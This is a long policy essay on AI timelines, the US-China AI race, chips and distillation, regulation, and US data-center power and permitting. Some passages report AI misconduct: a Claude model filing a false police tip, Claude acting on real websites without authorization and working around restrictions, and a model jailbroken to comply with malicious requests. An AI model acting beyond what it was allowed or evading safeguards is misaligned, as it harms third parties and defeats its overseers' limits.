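Anthropic's definition also named biology, where the evidence is weaker. The company announced in September that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. A month later nobody knew what the system did. Biologists need experiments to find that out, and experiments take longer than proofs. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished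 work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026).

Proofs also suit AI because a computer can check them. Forecasting contests complement them by testing judgment about events that no program can verify in advance. AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, the first time any AI had won, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). In a separate comparison, Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reported that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025, soon after Anthropic made its forecast, the professionals had led by 20 points.

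"Every" digital interface is a strict standard, and nobody has tested a model on all of them. But agents can clearly operate ordinary websites, and they sometimes do so when they shouldn't. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

METR's time horizons are the best evidence on how well models do long, independent work. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. METR (2026) reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on new, harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. If the trend continues, models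 will reach a 40-hour week in about January 2027 and four such weeks by about the end of August.

However, an employee who failed half of all three-day assignments would not be considered "very capable", and METR's 27-hour figure applies to tasks whose answers METR can check. Models also fall short on asking for clarification. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) examined cases in which Claude had acted on real websites without authorization. In most of them, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Longer time horizons alone will not fix this, and they give a model more time to do damage before anyone notices.

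Anthropic's wording of the physical property sets a low standard. Where laboratory robots exist, an AI system that can send them commands arguably meets it already. In 2025 the Foundation for American Innovation put the cost of building automated laboratories for the Department of Energy at $20 million to $40 million, so even a fast-thinking model's work may be delayed until somebody buys and installs the equipment. The foundation's own standard, car-building robots, is much higher than Anthropic's.

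AI with all four properties would still not be transformative until firms used it widely, which Anthropic's definition doesn't require.

### Why outside panels expect it later

Outside experts have given much later dates for a broader milestone. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) said 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

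Much of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from the word "every". Suppose that by a certain year there is a 99% chance that AI has overtaken top professionals in each of 100 occupations, and that the chances are independent. It will almost certainly have overtaken them in most occupations, which is roughly Anthropic's standard for disciplines. But the chance that it has done so in all 100 is only about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). Real occupations are not independent, since an advance that helps with accounting probably helps with auditing too, so the true effect is smaller. But a single occupation in which AI lags is still enough to delay the milestone.

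The two dates also describe different parts of a forecast. "As soon as late 2026" is near the early end of what the forecaster thinks possible, while a median is in the middle. One person could believe both that powerful AI might arrive in 2027 and that it will more likely arrive after 2035. The panel also answered several months before the autumn's mathematical results, which might have changed some minds.

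Differences in definition cannot explain most of the disagreement between the forecasts. Kokotajlo's threshold, matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, is nearly as demanding as the panel's, yet his figures add up to a 63% chance of reaching it by January 2033, while the panel's median is 2050. Anthropic found a similar disagreement in its own polling, published in *The AI expectations gap* (2026). In August 2026, its staff and the American public largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff who responded expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

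Which forecast a government should use depends on the decision. A model that can break codes or design pathogens is a national security problem even if it does other jobs badly, so the panel's milestone comes too late to guide a testing program. The milestone is more relevant to a program for retraining displaced workers across the economy. For claims about a decisive lead over China, the most important date may be when AI can automate AI research, which could come well before AI can do the work of every profession.

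### Light rules without a short timeline

Many arguments for light regulation do not depend on any of these dates. Trump's December 2025 order gave no such date. Lehane complained that American state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones, which would be equally true no matter when AGI arrived.

David Sacks, the president's technology adviser, is the most prominent example. In August 2025 he wrote on X that predictions of a rapid takeoff to AGI had proved wrong, since the leading models were performing at similar levels. In September 2026 he told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He blamed public concern on advocacy campaigns and media coverage (Rozen, *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by ‘fear-mongering playbook’*, 2026). These later remarks were about danger, and someone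 who thinks AI is safe could still expect AGI soon. But his case for light rules does not depend on AGI arriving soon. In June he had warned that overregulation could cost the United States its lead over China, which he put at six to nine months (Moriarty, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, 2026).

This version of the argument rests only on the race premise and the claim that rules slow the leader down, so a missed AGI date cannot refute it. One could make the same argument about aircraft or batteries.

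The argument for protecting a lead in AI is not urgent unless it relies on a forecast of transformative AI. Without transformative AI on the way, losing a lead of six to nine months means losing some sales and influence, which a country can win back later. An advocate who says the stakes are existential is relying on that forecast and needs to defend it.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers product liability, under which people harmed by an AI product can sue its maker, to an approval system. Constantin also noted that the EU's strict liability rules would start on 9 December 2026. Liability doesn't require anyone to predict when AGI will arrive, and it works well for harms that a company can afford to pay for. It works badly for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer many times over, because damage beyond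 the point of bankruptcy costs the company nothing extra. Relying on liability therefore makes more sense for someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely.

Sacks also told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, without asking for anything in return. This is hard to reconcile with his warning about China, since a three-month delay shortens the lead by three months whether a company or an agency imposes it. He could answer that a company can end its pause the day a Chinese rival catches up, while a regulator might take years to repeal a rule.

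## The race with China: how close it is and what a lead is worth

Sacks's estimate of six to nine months covers only how far ahead American developers are. People who say that the United States is in a race with China usually also mean that China is trying to build transformative AI as fast as it can, and that whoever gets there first will keep the advantage. Each of these three claims can be true without the others. For example, China could be close behind without hurrying, or it could be hurrying even though getting there first would bring little lasting advantage.

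### How many months behind

China's best-known models are open-weight: the developer publishes the model's internal numbers, so anyone can download and run it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched each open-weight model's score on a combined index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

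The lag grows by a day every day until the next release, so it is fairer to compare models on the day their weights came out:

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind closed models at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 175 |

The lag shrank across the three Chinese models, but three releases are weak evidence of a trend. Amazon's result also shows that the lag of open-weight models is not the same as a country's lag. American companies keep their best models closed, and some Chinese companies now do too. Alibaba, for example, released its flagship Qwen4-Max in November without the weights. Hidden models could make the true gap wider or narrower. Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier in private,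 and the internal OpenAI model that disproved the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture suggests that unreleased American models are very strong.

The measured lag also depends on the test. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index, and in October it put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, sometimes without meaning to, so the private results are probably the better guide to how a model will do on unfamiliar work.

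The apparent gap also depends on the day it is measured. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that when the model appeared on 23 October, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its main index, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. Seventeen days later, Anthropic released Fable 5.2. An advocate can make China look closer or further behind by choosing which of the two dates to quote. Most of these measurements fall between three and ten months, and Sacks's estimate is well inside that range.

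### A much wider gap in computing power

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compared one of China's largest AI data centers, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Huawei site had roughly 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Horinger data center at the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and projects 141,000 by early 2028. The analysts use satellite photographs of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the servers can draw without overheating, then combine that with what they know about Huawei's chips. To judge whether a building is running, they look for turning fans, water vapor above the cooling towers and cars parked outside.

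Its servers draw 170 megawatts before cooling, or about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing. A real H100 needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling. China has enough cheap electricity to tolerate the waste, but it cannot make enough chips.

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) multiplies the performance of each company's chips by the number produced, and estimates that Huawei will make about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to a processor fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but by then Nvidia should also get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these factors would put Huawei's output from Chinese memory at around 1% of Nvidia's.

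Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand at home. Chinese chips are also held back by their software, which Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes as unstable and badly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips whenever they can get them.

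### Why the models are closer than the chips

China would be much further behind if the ability of its models depended only on its chip production. By Aschenbrenner's estimate, the effective computing power behind frontier models grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a twenty-fifth of the leader's computing power would be about 1.4 years behind (log₁₀ 25 ≈ 1.4). A lag of 93 days would mean the leader had only 1.8 times as much computing power. Chinese developers must be making up the difference in other ways.

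A company with fewer chips can still build an excellent model by putting a large share of them into it. A developer's final training run uses only some of its chips, while the rest run experiments and answer customers. Amodei pointed out in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025 that DeepSeek and its American rivals all had many more chips than their best-known models had needed. Followers also need fewer experiments, because published papers and rival products show them which ideas work.

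Another way is to use American chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, lists several routes. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models in Southeast Asian data centers on chips they could not legally import. This is legal because American export rules cover the sale of chips but not their remote use. Chinese developers therefore have more computing power than Huawei's production alone would provide.

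The most disputed explanation is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models, and calls this "systematic industrial espionage". In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of doing this on an industrial scale.

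*国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) gives the Chinese side. Moonshot attributes the jump in Kimi K3's performance to its own designs, including a new training optimizer and attention mechanism (the part of a model that relates words to each other). 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro improved again after the American companies had tightened their defenses, and calls this a counterexample to the idea that Chinese models depend entirely on copying.

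It contradicts little beyond the word "entirely", because a company can invent a better architecture and still train it on answers from another company's model, including answers it collected before the defenses went up. The accusers also have not shown how many months distillation saves. In November, Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who considered distillation the main reason the gap was narrowing, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

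佘 also observes that distillation helps a follower catch up but cannot make it the leader. If the American officials are right about how much China relies on distillation, China is therefore less likely to reach transformative AI first. Anthropic warns both that China depends on copying and that it might overtake the United States. Since copying alone would not put China ahead, the second warning depends on some other factor, such as a large supply of imported chips.

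Imported chips could be enough. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so three million of them would equal about 37 Horingers.

Anyone who wants to protect the American lead therefore has good reason to start with export controls and security at the AI laboratories. Anthropic's three recommendations in *2028* are to close the gaps in export controls, restrict and deter distillation, and promote exports of American AI. They do not include subsidies, faster permits or relief from state laws. Anthropic would gain from the first two recommendations, since a competitor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, costs half as much to use as Claude Opus 5.5. However, the estimates of chip supply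 come from groups that do not sell a rival model.

The shortage of chips also limits how many copies of a good model China can run at once, which benchmarks don't show because they measure how capable one copy is. If AI systems start doing most AI research, a small gap in quality could widen, because the country with more chips could have more copies working on it.

### Is China sprinting?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI governance, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the race began mostly as a story told in the West. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the picture of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They agree, and see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They compare the technology industry's lobbying to earlier cases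 in which groups with privileged information exaggerated a foreign threat.

The most explicit calls for a sprint have been American. In 2024, a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Some people who now warn about China used to warn about racing it. In 2017, Amodei said that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. The US government hasn't acted consistently on its own account of the race, either. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship H200s to China under certain conditions.

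The best reply is that China wanted to lead in AI without any American provocation, as its own policy documents show. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Lehane probably took his date from this plan when he said the Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. Anthropic adds that Beijing has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and semiconductors, and that its main chip programs began years before the American export controls.

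But these documents are about building an AI industry and spreading its use, not about a race to superintelligence. The 2017 plan set targets for the industry's size, including a core AI sector worth more than a trillion yuan. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mostly about adoption, and calls for AI devices and agents to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A government that expected superintelligence within three years, and believed it would be decisive, would be unlikely to make the spread of smart devices its headline target. That target fits better with a government that expects AI to matter the way electricity did.

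Chinese companies' ambitions go beyond their government's plans. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective. In October 2026, Beijing proposed export restrictions on 23 AI technologies. The draft is much less strict than nuclear secrecy, since it exempts published research and promises simpler licensing for open-source releases, but it weakens the argument that relies on China's lack of technology controls.

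On this evidence, China wants to lead in AI, and some of its companies want to build AGI. It is much less clear that its government is running a crash program, though public documents could not rule one out. Even a secret program would need chips. If the government were gathering every chip it could into one effort, analysts would expect to see an enormous site, but one of the largest they have found has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

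### What three months could be worth

Amadori and colleagues call the belief in a decisive strategic advantage the "dominance doctrine". It holds that once AI takes over AI research, the leader will pull away and use its lead to develop weapons, such as hacking tools that prevent an enemy from retaliating or missile defenses that can defeat a nuclear strike. The leader will then disarm its rivals, or threaten to. The doctrine also assumes that the leader can control what it has built.

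Faster AI progress could make a lead more valuable without making it longer. If AI compresses ten years of progress into one, as Aschenbrenner expected, a three-month lead would contain two and a half years of progress at the old pace. However, the follower would reach the same point three months later and speed up too, unless the leader used those three months to stop it.

A three-month lead in AI could more plausibly produce a military advantage through software than through hardware. Anthropic argues that a government could within weeks deploy a new ability to find software vulnerabilities. Missile interceptors need factories, test ranges and launch sites, which would be hard to build in three months even with excellent designs. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, doubts that even superintelligence could easily defeat a nuclear power's countermeasures.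 Others expect spies to steal any advantage before it becomes decisive.

Amodei made a cautious case for a decisive lead in January 2025. He saw "at least the possibility" that AI systems able to improve AI could turn a temporary lead into a durable one. He described two possible outcomes for 2026 and 2027: the United States and China would both have powerful AI if China obtained millions of chips, and only the United States and its allies would have it if China did not. Neither outcome matches the situation so far, because China is very short of chips, yet its best public models are months behind.

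His company had earlier made a bolder prediction. In a pitch deck that Amadori and colleagues quote from TechCrunch, Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Those later cycles are only beginning, but a three-month lag at the end of 2026 is early evidence against the prediction.

Even Ó hÉigeartaigh considers it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader consolidate its advantage indefinitely. Nobody has established where that point is, or whether a lead of a few months would be enough once a country reached it.

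### The case for adoption over invention

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise that the first country to invent something gets most of the benefit. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they separate advances in AI methods from the products built on them and from the adoption of those products. Adoption happens only as fast as people and institutions can change. Their main example is electricity, which took about four decades to bring large productivity gains to American factories because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked.

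If AI spreads that slowly, a three-month lead in models is worth very little, because both countries will still be adopting models from several years earlier. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a historical version of this argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Germany led in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States rose further because it trained more ordinary engineers and spread machine production across its economy.

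AI may well spread faster than electricity did. A factory owner in 1900 had to tear out the steam engine and its shafts, whereas an AI agent can use the software an office already has. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI, on which the dominance doctrine depends, out of their analysis. An intelligence agency could use a model that finds unknown flaws in an enemy's networks without waiting for hospitals and law firms to reorganize. Their argument is therefore strong against the claim that a short lead would decide which economy wins, but it applies much less to a sudden military advantage.

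Despite its reputation as a China hawk, Anthropic agrees with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum that the race has no finish line. *2028* divides the contest into four fronts: model ability, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability during the transition. It ranks ability first. Yet in the paper's pessimistic scenario, Chinese models in 2028 are still slightly worse than American ones, and China gains the advantage by putting them to use faster and selling them more cheaply.

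In the optimistic scenario, tighter controls have given the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. By the rough tenfold-a-year rule, that would require 10 to 100 times as much effective computing power as China has. The paper cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave America with about 11 times as much as China's AI sector, which is near the bottom of that range. Such a lead is therefore conceivable if enforcement is good and copying stops, but it would be several times larger than the one visible in public models today.

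Anthropic argues that a long lead would make AI safer, because companies in a close race feel pressure to skip tests and governments hesitate to require them. Rendall and colleagues argue instead that a country visibly pursuing a decisive lead frightens its rival into racing and may even provoke an attack. Taiwan is the obvious flashpoint, since it makes most of the world's advanced chips and China claims it. Nobody can count AI capability the way inspectors count missiles, so each government may misjudge who is ahead, and both could enter a crisis expecting to win.

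### Mutually assured deregulation

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, rejects the argument that the race justifies light regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri argues that this belief rests on three false assumptions: that a lead will last, that regulation slows innovation substantially, and that moving faster without safeguards makes a country safer overall.

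If the United States and China both relax their safety rules, both can end up worse off. Suppose each country requires a safety test that delays every model by a month. If the United States alone drops the test, it gains a month. China then drops its own test to keep up. Both countries now release models a month sooner, so the gap between them is unchanged, but both have untested models in use.

Abiri adds that much of the danger falls on the country that deregulates. A model that helps an amateur make a pathogen threatens the people near that amateur, whichever country trained the model. The lead also soon disappears, and Abiri cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months.

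The two-point gap may correspond to a large difference in ability on harder work, because test scores bunch together as models approach the maximum. If Chinese developers caught up partly through smuggled chips and distillation, better enforcement might also make the next lead last longer.

The evidence that regulation does little harm to innovation also comes from other fields. Abiri acknowledges in a footnote that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. Car makers had years to adapt to emissions standards and built better engines as a result. Even if AI rules did as little harm over a decade, they could delay development by a month or two at the start, and those months matter to people who believe a lead could be decisive.

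Abiri's argument that a lead is worthless relies on AI capabilities spreading quickly. But if they do, American safety rules will not keep dangerous capabilities out of the world for long either. Anthropic cites a US government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for evading safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Once a developer publishes the weights of a model like that, no American licensing law can recall them. Domestic rules can still provide time to prepare defenses, a more modest benefit than Abiri promises.

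Abiri also treats all deregulation alike, but repealing a rule against biased hiring software would neither speed up a frontier laboratory nor help anyone make a weapon. The argument works best against dropping tests for catastrophic misuse, because doing so would bring only a brief gain in speed and could cause enormous harm. It doesn't show that one country should keep every rule regardless of what the other does. In the example above, both countries would be better off if both kept the test, but each would still want to know that the other was running it.

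### The talks between Trump and Xi

Governments began to discuss such restraint in the autumn of 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not describe any. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

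Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such commitment in any written statement released after the talks. Such a commitment would have extended the November 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The talks are evidence against the claim that China will never discuss limits, which advocates of racing often treat as obvious, but they are much weaker evidence that China would accept any. Neither government agreed to delay a model, cap a training run or admit an inspector, and promising human control conceded little because both militaries want it anyway. An incident channel is useful because, if a model escapes its developer's control and attacks networks in both countries, officials who can reach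 each other are less likely to mistake the accident for an act of war.

Some cooperation does not require trust. Rendall and colleagues note that no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system, so each has a reason to share methods for preventing that. During the Cold War, the United States similarly told the Soviet Union about the locks that stop unauthorized people from using nuclear weapons.

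A limit on training would need verification. The photographs of Horinger suggest that this is partly feasible, since a private research group can estimate a data center's capacity from its cooling towers. But satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or serving customers, or who is renting a data center in Malaysia. Finding that out would require inspectors or monitoring equipment on the chips, which neither government has publicly offered to accept.

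## Power and permitting: what was asked, what was granted and whether electricity is the limit

China has more electricity than its AI developers can use, but too few chips. American developers have told the US government that they have enough chips but too little electricity.

### Fifty gigawatts, then a hundred a year

All U.S. data centers together used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, an average of about 20 GW, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. In March 2025, Anthropic asked for another 50 GW by 2027 for AI alone, two and a half times that average.

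Anthropic revised its figures four months later in *Build AI in America* (2025), which projected that a single training run would need 2 GW in 2027 and 5 GW in 2028. The March submission had projected that a run would need 5 GW in 2027. The paper also estimated that the American AI industry would need 50 GW in total by 2028, whereas in March the company had asked for 50 *additional* GW by 2027.

Anthropic reached the new total partly by assuming that four or five leading developers would each need 5 GW for training, or 20 to 25 GW together. Many experts expect that answering users will take at least as much again. The company also cited outside projections, including a RAND Corporation estimate of 117 GW worldwide by 2028, extrapolated from chip production. These are estimates of how much power developers will want if growth continues, not of how much the United States needs to stay ahead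 of China. For comparison, the Huawei site in Horinger, one of China's largest, draws 170 megawatts before cooling.

OpenAI asked for more on 27 October 2025, when Lehane (2025), by then its chief global affairs officer, urged the White House to set a national target of 100 GW of new capacity a year, about twice what the country had added in 2024. Meeting that target would add 500 GW over five years. According to the America First Policy Institute, the Energy Department found that major projections of added data center demand by 2030 ranged from 35 to 108 GW.

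The mismatch is smaller than it looks because OpenAI's target also covers the rest of the economy and the replacement of old plants, and because capacity measures a plant's maximum output, which few plants sustain. If the 500 GW were all solar panels averaging 25% of capacity, they would produce about 125 GW on average. Even so, AI accounts for only part of the target, so an official could reject the 100 GW figure while accepting everything OpenAI says about AI.

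### The electron gap

Lehane's main evidence was an "electron gap". In 2024, he wrote, China added 429 GW of power capacity and the United States 51 GW. He gave the American figure as 12% in a sentence that seems to be about global growth, but it is 12% of China's figure. (If 51 GW were 12% of the world's additions, the whole world would have added 425 GW, less than China did alone.)

The comparison leaves out demand. China uses more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and its consumption grew by about 7% in 2024, mostly because of factories, homes and vehicles. American consumption had grown by less than 1% a year for two decades. Ostrovsky (2026) points out in Epoch AI's guide *What you need to know about AI energy use* that inflation-adjusted American electricity prices have stayed roughly flat since the early 2000s. Prices would have climbed if the country had needed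 far more power than it could build. The slow growth in American supply is therefore weak evidence that the country cannot build faster.

Lehane also compared capacity rather than the energy produced. About 357 GW of China's additions were wind and solar. If the solar panels run at 15% of capacity and the wind turbines at 25%, they produce about 60 GW on average. Most of what the United States added was solar panels and batteries, so the US figure falls too. After this correction, the absolute gap is much smaller, but China is still far ahead.

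The same pattern held in 2025. Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War* compares 434 GW of new Chinese wind and solar with 53 GW of new American utility-scale generation and storage. It warns that these categories differ and that a gigawatt of solar panels does not deliver a gigawatt to a data center.

The most important omission is AI's share of China's new power capacity. Horinger's servers draw the equivalent of 0.04% of the capacity China added in 2024. Chinese power plants give Chinese developers an advantage only if the developers have enough chips, and Huawei cannot make enough. If the chip supply improved, China could expand its data centers quickly. That makes the electron gap a reasonable worry about the 2030s, but it does little to support the claim that electricity will decide a race that ends in 2027.

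### How a data center gets its power

A company opening a one-gigawatt campus first needs a site. It also needs land-use and environmental permits for the data center and for any new power plant or transmission line. These permits can come from federal, state and local authorities. *Build AI in America* says state and local zoning is especially burdensome and among the most common reasons energy projects fail.

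Some projects then need federal environmental review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which applies when a federal agency has to make a decision, such as whether to lease land, lend money or grant a permit. A full study commonly takes two years or more, but a data center on private land may not need one.

Then the company asks for interconnection. Applicants wait in a queue for grid studies, and when one drops out, engineers may have to redo the studies for those behind it. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* reports that the median power plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and, more recently, 55 months. S&P Global reports that the queue takes six years or more in some important markets.

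The company also has to buy transformers, which change the voltage of the supply. Their lead time was 24 to 30 months before the AI boom and is now four or five years, according to NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*. Bringing in power from far away may require a new transmission line. Lehane's example was the Cardinal-Hickory Creek line in the Midwest, which took 13 years.

A company can avoid most of this by generating its own electricity on site, an approach called "behind the meter" because the power never passes through the utility's meter. Ostrovsky notes that xAI, now part of SpaceX, used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days. Anthropic estimates that a conventional gas plant takes at least two years to build once it has its permits.

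| Step or route | Approximate lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Small gas turbines on the site | 4 months in the fastest case | Ostrovsky |
| Construction of a gigawatt-scale data center | Up to 2 years | Anthropic |
| Construction of a conventional gas plant | 2 years or more after permits | Anthropic |
| Transformers | 4 to 5 years | NYU DRI |
| Interconnection of a new power plant | 55 months (median) | Works in Progress |
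| New transmission line | More than 10 years on average | Anthropic |

These times overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total wait. A company can order transformers while it waits for a permit, or buy a site where somebody else has already obtained a connection. But the site can't open until the slowest necessary step is complete. A power plant that joined the queue in March 2025, when Anthropic said powerful AI could emerge by 2027, would be connected around October 2029 if it waited the median time. That is too late for Anthropic's forecast, whereas small on-site turbines could easily be ready in time.

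### What the White House granted

Federal help began before the companies made their 2025 requests. On 14 January 2025, in his last week in office, Joe Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments each to find at least three sites on federal land for very large AI data centers. Developers would lease the land, pay for all construction and supply enough new clean power to match their use. Biden wanted the sites running by the end of 2027.

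Trump revoked that order on 23 July 2025 and signed another, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. He kept the offer of federal land and dropped the clean-power condition. The new order covers projects that add more than 100 megawatts of load or cost at least $500 million, along with the power plants and lines that serve them. It directs agencies to identify types of work that they can exempt from detailed NEPA review, and to presume that federal funding does not trigger such a review if it covers less than half of a project's cost. It also directs the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up permits under the air and water laws.

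The White House published America's AI Action Plan on the same day. Its infrastructure chapter repeats most of these measures and proposes a nationwide Clean Water Act permit for data centers, so that developers would not need individual permits. For the grid, it recommends keeping existing plants from closing early, getting more out of existing lines, and giving priority to plants that can run on demand, including nuclear and geothermal ones. It contains no target in gigawatts.

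The companies therefore got much of the faster federal permitting they had asked for. But the federal government can speed up only its own decisions, and many data centers on private land need few federal approvals. It has little control over local zoning, grid connection queues or the supply of transformers.

Building on federal land avoids local zoning. In April 2025 the Energy Department listed 16 possible sites, and in July it chose four: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. A developer at Oak Ridge still needs transformers and either a grid connection or its own power plant. A commentary in Canary Media objects to pairing data centers on federal land with taxpayer-funded nuclear plants that would otherwise be uneconomical and are exempt from strict safety scrutiny.

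### The Energy Department's request to FERC

The administration's most ambitious attempt to shorten the queue went through FERC, the independent regulator of interstate transmission. On 23 October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright used his legal power to propose that the commission set standard rules for connecting large loads, meaning customers that need more than 20 megawatts. According to FERC's summary, his questions included whether customers who agree to cut their use when the grid is short of power could get their connection studies done within 60 days, and whether large customers should pay for all the upgrades they need. Lehane welcomed the proposal four days later.

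Wright asked for final action by the end of April 2026. On 16 April FERC promised to act by the end of June, according to the Troutman Energy Report. In December 2025 it had already told PJM, the country's largest grid operator, which serves 13 states and Washington, D.C., to offer new kinds of service to data centers built beside power plants. Sidley's *FERC Charts a New Path for Large Load Co-Location in PJM* (2026) explains that if a data center accepts an enforceable limit on what it draws from the grid, PJM may not need to reserve enough capacity for its full demand. In January 2026 FERC approved a proposal from SPP, the grid operator for much of the central United States, to create a special process for large loads.

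FERC responded to Wright's request on 18 June 2026 by sending separate orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates, rather than writing the national rule he wanted (Wilson and Li, 2026, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*). Each operator had 60 days to justify its existing rules or propose better ones. FERC raised the threshold for a large load to 50 megawatts and encouraged most of the operators to complete studies in 60 to 90 days. It also wanted big customers to make financial commitments, so that other customers would not pay for upgrades if a data center never opened.

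Wilson and Li expect the orders to shorten the queues in the long term but have little immediate effect. They also think FERC made its orders harder to overturn by addressing only operators it already regulates. FERC claimed exclusive authority over the terms of interstate transmission service for large loads, but left retail sales and the siting of power plants to the states. The six regions serve nearly two-thirds of the country's demand. FERC left the rulemaking open for the other regions, according to White & Case.

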